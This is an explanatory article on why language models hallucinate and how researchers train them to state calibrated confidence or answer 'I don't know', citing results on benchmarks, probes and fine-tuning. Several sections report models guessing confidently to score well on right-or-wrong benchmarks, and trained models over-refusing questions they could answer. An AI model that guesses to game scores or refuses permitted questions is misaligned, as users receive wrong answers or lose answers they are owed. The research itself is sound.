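The bound is nearly exact for birthdays. If the training text contains nothing about someone's birthday, and the model must name a date, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

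Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. The chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it processes the word as four tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that appears nowhere in its data.

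### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model lacks a fact that someone asks about, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen exactly once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many facts are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

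For arbitrary facts with no pattern to them, the bound with its corrections is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $sr$ is the share of once-seen facts, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The corrections matter for small datasets. With a million examples, a 20% share of once-seen birthdays guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a calibrated model. With 100 million it guarantees about 18%. The bound holds even if the training text contains many honest "I don't know" answers.

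Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof (2024) did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the proof's bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how regularly probability is spread over unseen facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. In very simple word-pair models trained on film facts, the rate of invented facts rose from about 0 to 50% as the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%. They then fine-tuned small neural networks on invented biographies, and late in training repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. This made a small T5 model's calibration worse but cut its invented facts by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased invented facts, and early repetition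 improved results by only 8 to 10%. So making calibration worse can reduce errors, as the bound allows, but it doesn't always.

A developer can also avoid these errors altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise writes "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Errors are therefore unavoidable only for models that predict text well and write whatever they predict. Such a model's probabilities still indicate its uncertainty. If it gave every date a probability of 1/365, anyone who could see those probabilities would know not to trust the date it wrote.

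### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to write "I don't know" when its probabilities are this spread out. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage them from doing so. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better choice at any level of doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

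This can make a less reliable model look better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

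*FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of recent financial knowledge, reports a more extreme case. GPT-6-Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose one of four answers. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time and got 98.4% of its remaining answers right. With abstentions counted as errors, it scored 3.5%, the lowest of five models. That score is partly fair as a measure of usefulness, because the model withheld many answers that it would have got right.

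Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how much credit abstaining would earn, the remedy improved every model's score. The experiment shows that whether a remedy looks worthwhile can depend on the choice of score. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are why models keep guessing, because Kalai and colleagues didn't observe how developers make decisions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-6-Astra often abstain despite those benchmarks.

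### Separating ignorance from variety

A language model may spread probability across many next tokens because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations would be good, and even calibrated token probabilities don't separate these two causes. The probes that Ahdritz and colleagues trained in 2024 suggest that pretrained networks nevertheless represent the difference.

Their main comparison used the LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, roughly equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely words. They attributed the small model's uncertainty to ignorance if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and to unpredictable text if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They balanced the two classes by the preceding token, since almost any word can follow a period. The linear probe read the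 small model's middle layers.

| Method | Test text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the small model's entropy | Wikipedia | 0.54 |
| Same, after fine-tuning its last layer on the large model's predictions | Wikipedia | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | Wikipedia | 0.93 |
| Linear probe trained on Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 0.88 |
| Linear probe trained on Wikipedia | European Parliament proceedings | 0.81 |
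| Linear probe trained on Wikipedia | Program code | 0.79 |

The task was easier than real use because it left out tokens for which the large model had moderate confidence. Including them lowered the probe's accuracy on Wikipedia from 85% to about 75%.

The probe learned from a larger model's predictions, but the developers of the largest models have no larger model to use. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no labels. They completed a prompt such as "Vänern is the largest lake in" with one of the small model's own answers, then placed the completed sentence before the prompt as if it were a separate document. If only one answer can be right, a model that hasn't learned it should tend to copy the answer it was given. "Sweden has beautiful" can be completed in many ways, so an earlier document that mentions landscapes doesn't make "lakes" wrong. The researchers repeated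 the test with several answers for each prompt and used the lowest resulting entropy as the signal. It reached an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, compared with about 0.55 for the entropy on the original prompt. The test failed on the Pythia models, which tended to copy whatever came before.

### A token for "I don't know"

These methods read uncertainty from outside the model's text. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, tried to make it part of the output. They added a special token, [IDK], to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text with a modified target. When the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target probability moves from the correct token to [IDK]. The share that moves is

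$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

The denominator is the probability of the model's top prediction, and $\Pi$ is a cap, set at one half. If a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 30%, $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% [IDK]. If "France" is already the top prediction, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty, $-\log(1 - p(\text{[IDK]}))$, discourages needless use of the token. The uncertainty labels come from comparing the model's predictions with the training text, so nobody has to write them by hand.

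[IDK] can become the top prediction even though it never gets more than half of the target, because it gets a share whenever the correct token isn't the model's top prediction. Suppose a model gives one name 5% and 95 other names 1% each, and these probabilities are accurate. Whenever one of the 95 is correct, $\lambda$ is 0.4. On average, [IDK] then gets 38% of the target at the start of training, far more than any name. For the biographer's three possible years, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same calculation gives [IDK] only 12%, so the model would still write 1851.

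Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens. They compared the trained model with the original and with a method that answers only if more than half of the sampled answers agree.

| | TriviaQA: right, of those answered | TriviaQA: right, of all | PopQA: right, of those answered | PopQA: right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
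| Answer spread | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| [IDK] training | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model abstained on about 28% of the questions and gave as many correct answers as before. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, it lost about two fifths of its correct answers. Further training on the same text without the token changed little, so the gains didn't come from new knowledge. Answer spread did almost as well on TriviaQA, which suggests that much of the information was already in the original model. Training made that information available in a single token, without repeated sampling.

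The method has weaknesses. Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters lost much of their ability to predict text. In a manual check of 200 questions that the trained Mistral model failed to answer correctly, 68.5% of the responses repeated the earlier wrong answer, and 9% replaced a correct one. The formula also shifts probability to [IDK] when the model predicts a different but reasonable word. If the text continues "Sweden has beautiful" with "lakes" and the model preferred "landscapes", [IDK] gets part of the target probability even though the model lacked no fact. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to tokens such as names, where a wrong prediction usually does mean missing knowledge.

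Later results are mixed. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right. They conclude that [IDK] training improves these predictions, but in their results the [IDK] version of Mistral beat the original on only 7 of 16 datasets, and its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 67% against 69%. They also found that a probe trained on one dataset was often close to chance on another, although probes transferred somewhat between related tasks such as arithmetic problems. Ahdritz and colleagues found broad transfer, but their experiments involved classifying single tokens, not predicting whether an answer was right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), which fine-tunes models on questions and answers with a similar token, found that removing the token from the training targets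 raised ordinary accuracy for both models tested.

### From probabilities to words

A pretrained model can thus assign good probabilities to its answers and still give a reader no useful sign of doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that token probabilities, stated confidence and behavior such as hedging are separate signals, and that one can be well calibrated while another is not. Most users, and most programs that act on a model's output, receive only the text. To estimate a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, Nakkiran and colleagues had to draw 50 answers to each question and, for many questions, use a second model to group them by meaning.

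Log loss doesn't close this gap by itself, because it scores "I'm about 70% sure" only as more of the writer's words to predict. The stated number can therefore differ from the network's internal probabilities indefinitely without raising the loss.

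## The first experiments: training on a model's own graded answers

Log loss trains a model to reproduce whatever confidence figures its training text contains. If those figures come from testing the model itself, the model can learn how often its own answers are right. Two groups of researchers tried this in 2022 by having a model answer questions, grading the answers, and training the model to predict the grades.

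### CalibratedMath

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after each answer. For this they built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks that include addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below some limit. A program generates the questions, and most tasks have easier and harder types that differ in the number of digits and the way the numbers are written.

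Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3 struggled with different questions than people do, so a model that copied human expressions of doubt would have expressed doubt about the wrong questions. GPT-3's success rate also varied widely between question types, so it couldn't do well by always stating the same confidence. Smaller models, by contrast, got so many questions wrong that stating "0%" every time would have been reasonably calibrated.

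To set the confidence targets, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each type, recorded GPT-3's answers and calculated the fraction it got right:

$$\hat p_T = \mathbb{E}_{q \in T}\,[\mathbb{I}(a_M)]$$

Here $T$ is a question type, $q$ is a question, $a_M$ is the model's answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 right, all 100 training examples ended with "Confidence: 61%", including the 39 with wrong answers. This gave about 10,000 examples. A second version of the data replaced the percentages with five labels, each covering 20 percentage points. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than "lowest" to "highest", so the words' ordinary meanings seem to have contributed little.

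These targets are crude. The answer "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication. Training on them for too long can also make the stated confidence worse. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions of the same type right. Ideally it would state 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, but the target for both is 50%, so further training pushes both figures toward 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored the stated confidence against whether each answer was correct. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when that score was no longer improving.

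They compared stated confidence with two probabilities taken from the network. One was the probability GPT-3 gave to its own answer, which needs no training. For the other, which they call the indirect logit, they added "True/false:" after the answer and used the probability of "True" as the next token. They fine-tuned the model to predict this token from whether each answer was right, so the labels were more precise than the ones for stated confidence. Their simplest baseline gave every question the same confidence, chosen to score best on the training set.

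### Calibration on new kinds of arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction questions and tested it on two other sets. Multi-answer questions, such as "Name any number smaller than 621", were much easier for GPT-3. Its median success rate across question types was 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions. Multiply-divide questions, which have a single right answer, were somewhat harder than the training questions.

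The table also includes two simpler predictors that the researchers used to investigate what GPT-3 had learned. Calibration error here is a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

| Method | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, percentages | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
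| Stated confidence, five labels | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same figure for every question | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Simple cues, such as number of digits | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

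Stated confidence was much better calibrated on addition and subtraction than on either test set. Lin and colleagues show this as a curve and don't give a single number for it.

Stated percentages did best by far on the Multi-answer questions. The probability of the answer did badly there because, as with paraphrases, the model spreads its probability over many correct answers. If a question asks for a number smaller than 621, for example, hundreds of answers are right, so each gets a low probability.

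Much of the advantage came from stating higher confidence on average. The baseline's scores imply that it stated about 26% for every question, while GPT-3 got about 57% of the Multi-answer questions right. That gap of 0.31 accounts for 0.31², or about 0.10, of the baseline's Brier score of 0.341. A baseline that stated 57% every time would have scored about 0.24, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.220. Still, GPT-3 was given no separate indication that the new questions were easier, so its higher confidence must have come from the questions or from its answers to them.

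GPT-3 remained underconfident on the Multi-answer questions, perhaps partly because of the range of confidence figures in its training data. It seemed to write a percentage only if that exact figure had appeared in training. When Lin and colleagues trained it on Multiply-divide questions instead, very few of the target confidence figures were above 50%, and its Brier score on the Multi-answer questions worsened from 0.220 to 0.363.

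### Testing for simple cues

Arithmetic problems with longer numbers are usually harder, so GPT-3 might have learned only to state lower confidence when it saw more digits. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same targets, using only the number of digits, the operation and the format of the numbers. GPT-3's stated percentages had clearly better Brier scores than this model's predictions on both test sets, but the version with five labels beat the simple model by less than 0.01 on the Multi-answer questions.

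In slides for a talk about the work, Lin and colleagues ask whether GPT-3 just uses simple cues and answer, "Not for heuristics we tested." They are right to be cautious, because GPT-3 may have used a cue they didn't test, such as treating questions that begin with "Name any" as generally easy.

Two results also count against the possibility that GPT-3 had learned to write out the probability it gave to its answer. That probability was a poor guide on the Multi-answer questions, where stated confidence did best. On Multiply-divide questions, the performance of the two measures was only moderately correlated across question types.

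Lin and colleagues think it more likely that fine-tuning drew on features GPT-3 already had, though in the slides their answer is "Maybe". When they put 50 graded examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. For this test, they averaged the five figures to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability, instead of using the one it wrote. Fifty examples cover only a small part of the question types, so GPT-3 probably didn't learn new features from them. A linear probe could also partly separate right answers from wrong ones, but it was used on a different GPT-3 model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to compare the meanings of texts.

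### Calibration and honesty

Lin and colleagues were interested in calibration partly as a step toward honesty. They define a model as honest if it can communicate in words everything it represents internally, and does not misrepresent any of it. A model could be calibrated without being honest if it imitates a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. For example, a model that copies a good weather forecaster's probabilities of rain will be as well calibrated as the forecaster, even if its own activations encode different probabilities. A model can also be honest but badly calibrated, if it accurately reports an internal confidence that is too high.

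They argue that calibration on diverse questions is nevertheless evidence of honesty, because GPT-3 makes its own kinds of mistakes in arithmetic and so has no calibrated person to imitate. This rules out copying people, but GPT-3 could still have copied its success rate on each type of question from the fine-tuning data. A model that had memorized "61%" for one type of subtraction would be calibrated on those questions without representing anything about the particular answer it gave. So the evidence for honesty has to come from new types of question, where calibration was only moderate.

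### P(True): judging an answer after writing it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied a series of Anthropic's pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Its first method needed no training. After a model answers a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

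In earlier tests, the models were calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but answering those only requires comparing the given options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model rarely chose the new option when it was correct. Asking the models to judge a single answer as true or false worked much better.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. This is to be expected, because a model mostly writes answers that it rates as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before it judged one of them also helped,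 especially when the answers were short. The extra answers give the model information about how much its answers vary.

P(True) is still an estimate about the world. Whether George Washington was the first US president doesn't depend on who gave the answer, so a model can judge the answer without knowing anything about itself.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

In the second method, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Log loss on that question is then lowest when the model gives "I know" a probability of 2/3, the fraction of its answers that were right. Each question therefore has its own target,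 whereas in CalibratedMath all questions of a type share one.

P(IK) comes from an extra output that the researchers attached to the network and trained together with the rest of it, rather than from a confidence level in the model's written answer. They also tried training the model to write a percentage, but early experiments didn't show the large benefits they had hoped for on new tasks, so they used the extra output.

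Grading also avoids a weakness of answer spread. On a set of programming problems, spread predicted success less well as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. But a success rate can overstate what a model knows. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind CalibratedMath, suggested the question "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]?" About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picks numbers at random would get a P(IK) label of about 75% without knowing what a composite number is.

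To test how far the training carries over to new tasks, Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, passages with a missing word, and Python functions. They trained neither version on school word problems. For this comparison, a question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Test task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier score |
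|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia was well calibrated on trivia. On arithmetic it ranked the questions very well, but its overall confidence level was wrong, so its Brier score was poor for such good ranking. On the missing-word task, nearly all its estimates were far too low, and it would have scored better by giving 50% every time (a Brier score of 0.25). Training on more tasks improved the ranking of word problems, but the estimates there went from mostly too low to too high. The model's ability to rank questions by difficulty carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did.

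P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions included none. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. When the researchers placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. Hints that gave partial solutions to word problems also raised P(IK). Hints with faulty reasoning raised it by less, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

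### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is in general, not whether the model itself knows the answer. Few people know about rodeo halls of fame, so a model could give a low estimate just by recognizing that the subject is obscure. The test with the Wikipedia article doesn't settle this, because the article makes the question easier for any reader.

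A better test is to compare models that know different things. The researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and roughly equal ability. Model A had seen a high-quality dataset four times in pretraining, while Model B had seen it once, along with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training both to estimate P(IK) on trivia, they looked at test questions that only one model answered correctly.

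| Test questions | Mean estimate from A | Mean estimate from B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates on the questions it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, A and B should have given about the same estimates. The differences were only five to seven percentage points, however, so a user who saw 48% from B and 41% from A would have little reason to guess that B was right and A was wrong.

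In a second experiment, the researchers trained models A and B to predict their own and each other's success. When predicting B's success, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. When predicting A's success, both reached 0.863. So on trivia, the choice of starting model made little difference. But both models had trained on the same high-quality dataset, and models that shared less might differ more. Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging.

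### How many graded answers, and what to train

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, studied how much graded data the training needs and how much of the network has to change. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, once per question. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, both in its usual form and with the options removed so that the model had to write its own answer.

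Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5's grades as the labels for free-form answers. In a check on five subjects, GPT-3.5's estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 points for a program that searched the text for the exact reference answer.

They compared three ways to learn from the grades. The first trained a probe on the last layer of the unchanged network. The second used LoRA, so that training could also change the network's internal features. The third used LoRA and asked the model in words whether the proposed answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the probe was enough to beat methods that only prompt the model for its confidence. On free-form answers, good results required changing the internal features, and the third method did best. A probe on a different layer might have been enough, though, since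 Ahdritz and colleagues got their good results from middle layers.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and gains were small after about 5,000. Gekhman and colleagues needed far more, with millions of answers behind their labels. Like Lin and colleagues' result with 50 examples in a prompt, this suggests that the model already had some ability to recognize errors, since it could hardly learn to do so from scratch with so little data.

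Adding a term to the training loss to keep the trained network's predictions close to the original's greatly improved calibration, lowering the average ECE across the six models from 0.30 to 0.11. Average AUROC barely changed, at 0.70 without the term and 0.72 with it. Both values are well above chance, but many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones.

The training transferred fairly well to subjects almost absent from the training data, such as economics, and the trained models gave lower confidence on questions with no answer. Kapoor and colleagues also tested the models on 62 programming problems, although the training data contained no programming. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and from 0.47 to 0.70 for its chat version. LLaMA-2 7B went from 0.57 to 0.80, but it solved only two of the problems, so that figure means little. Calibration improved greatly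 for Mistral 7B, whose ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21, but got slightly worse for the other two. As with P(IK), ranking transferred more reliably than the level of confidence.

### One model's estimate of another's errors

Kapoor and colleagues also tried to find out what the trained models based their uncertainty estimates on. A model might learn which topics produce errors without assessing the answer at all. They compare this to an English speaker whose friend Alice dabbles in many languages. Given a record of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language, the English speaker could estimate her chance of an error just by recognizing the language, without understanding what she says.

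To test this, they kept the original right-or-wrong labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options, so that only the question could help predict the label. A model trained on this data did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. So recognizing difficult questions explains a good part of the performance, and assessing the answer improves it further.

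They then had models predict each other's errors. Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. Classifiers that used general-purpose sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, did about as well as probes on the models' own last layers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these uncertainty estimates are "likely not model-specific". A developer could therefore use an open model to estimate the reliability of a closed one, given a small set of graded answers.

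Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction, and a difference in tasks may explain why the two results seem to conflict. P(IK) is predicted from the question alone, while Kapoor and colleagues' models also saw the answer. A good student can mark a weaker student's exam by knowing the subject, without any insight into the other student. Mistral 7B was probably in that position, since it solved 17 of the 62 programming problems and LLaMA-2 7B solved two. The result shows that an outside model can judge another model's answers well, but it leaves open whether a model has extra information about itself, which later introspection experiments have tested more directly.

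### What remained unsolved

These experiments showed that the puzzle can be solved in principle. Comparing a model's answers with reference answers provides the missing information, and ordinary fine-tuning can put it into the network, as CalibratedMath showed for stated confidence. This only works directly where reference answers exist, but Lin and colleagues wanted calibrated models partly for economic forecasts and open problems in science, where nobody can grade the answers yet. For those, a developer has to rely on transfer from questions with known answers, and the level of confidence often transferred badly even between trivia and simple language tasks. Kadavath and colleagues add that their tests can't distinguish the truth from what people say is true.

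The labels also apply only to the version of the model that gave the answers. Lin and colleagues always scored confidence against the original GPT-3's answers, and Kapoor and colleagues used separate parameters for answering and for judging answers. If a single model does both, training its confidence can change its answers and make some of the labels wrong. Kapoor and colleagues expected this to make it hard to build such training into a model's normal development.

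Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty Distillation* that the confidence current models state when prompted still doesn't match their error rates. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes fine-tuning on heuristic confidence targets as limited in effectiveness and generalizability. CalibratedMath's averages by question type would count as such targets. Both papers propose their own methods, so they have a reason to stress the shortcomings of earlier ones. But Lin and colleagues had themselves called their approach less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. They used supervised fine-tuning partly because it was easier to do through OpenAI's interface.

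It was also still unclear whether models had learned to judge their own abilities or only how hard questions are in general, and a 2026 study of ten models returned to this question. The difference matters most where a model's abilities are unusual. A model that had learned only general difficulty would be confident about 2 × 3 × 7, which is easy for most people and most models, even if it was as bad at such arithmetic as GPT-3.

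## Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know"

For many purposes, a model only needs to answer the questions it can and write "I don't know" to the rest, without stating its confidence as a percentage. Goldberg objected to teaching this with demonstrations because the people who write them don't know what the model knows. Developers can get around this by testing the model before they write the demonstrations.

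1. Ask the model each training question several times, sampling at random so that its answers can differ.
2. Grade the answers and calculate the fraction that are right.
3. If the fraction reaches a chosen threshold, mark the question as known and use a correct answer as the target. Otherwise, mark it as unknown and use "I don't know" as the target.
4. Fine-tune the model on these questions and targets in the ordinary way.

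An early version of the method, *R-Tuning* (2023), asked each question only once. Later versions usually ask five or ten times.

### What the threshold costs

Suppose a model gets a question right in 4 of 10 tries. The question counts as unknown if the threshold is 0.5 and as known if it is 0.3. Given 100 such questions, a model that treats them as known gets about 40 right and 60 wrong, while a model that treats them as unknown doesn't answer any of them.

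A realistic training set also has easier and harder questions. Imagine 100 questions, of which the model always gets 30 right and always gets 30 wrong. The other 40 divide equally among success rates of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in 10. If the model learns its labels perfectly, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
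| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 changes only the ten questions with a 4 in 10 success rate. It removes six wrong answers and costs four right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, it is worth answering when the success rate $p$ satisfies

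$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A threshold of 0.5 therefore suits a user who considers the two equally important. A threshold of 0.3 suits a user who minds a wrong answer less than half as much, and 0.9 suits a user who minds it nine times as much.

Ten tries also give only a rough estimate. A model that answers a question correctly 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting five or more of the ten tries right, so a threshold of 0.5 would often label that question "known" by luck.

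### The Idk dataset

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, applied the procedure to Llama-2-7b-chat, using questions from TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times and used the strictest threshold, 1.0, which required all ten answers to be right. By this standard, 45% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known. The targets for known questions were correct answers that the model had generated.

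They counted a response as truthful if it was a right answer or a refusal of a question labeled unknown.

| Method | Right answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Best of ten answers, chosen by a reward model | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |

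After fine-tuning, only 6% of the model's responses were wrong answers. But it also refused more than two fifths of the questions that the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten, and these refusals made up 19% of its responses.

Preference training recovered many of those answers. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half the data, then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses to the other half. The pairs ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for questions the model knew, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions it didn't. This directly penalized unnecessary refusals, but the model also refused fewer of the questions it didn't know.

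The truthful rate makes cautious models look better than they are, because with a threshold of 1.0 it gives credit for refusing a question that the model gets right nine times in ten. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches used to test transfer, 75.4% of the questions counted as unknown, so a model that refused every question would have scored 75.4%. The best trained model scored 72.3%.

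### Alignment for Honesty

Also in 2024, Yang, Chern and colleagues, in *Alignment for Honesty*, set the threshold near the opposite extreme, at 0.1, so a question counted as known if at least one in ten of the model's answers was right. They fine-tuned Llama-2-chat models on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and mainly report results for the 13-billion-parameter version.

The prudence score is the share of questions the trained model refuses, out of those that the original model failed and the trained model still doesn't answer correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share the trained model refuses out of the questions the original model got right.

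A yes-or-no label is the same for a question with a 20% success rate as for one with a 90% success rate, so they also tried targets that keep more information about the success rate. In one version, the answer to a known question begins with a confidence level, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm fairly confident that". Another version makes a separate training example from each of the ten sampled answers, keeping the right ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know".

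| Training targets | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction in the prompt | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Same, with confidence as a percentage | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One example per sampled answer | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The original model's accuracy was 73.7%. Adding confidence in words greatly increased prudence and barely reduced accuracy, so the finer labels seem to help. However, Yang and colleagues did not check whether the stated confidence was calibrated.

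The last row is harder to interpret. A question with a 4 in 10 success rate produces four examples with an answer and six with "I don't know". Log loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability 60%, as with the labels for P(IK). But in testing the model always wrote its most probable next token, so a model that had learned this perfectly would refuse that question every time. This effectively raises the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.5, which probably explains much of the increase in both kinds of refusal.

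Cheng and colleagues preserved degrees of confidence in another way. They labeled the same questions using ten different thresholds, combined the results, and began each prompt with a line giving the level of caution. Users could then choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

### Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* uses the success rate to set how strongly each example affects training. Researchers at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST published it in April 2026.

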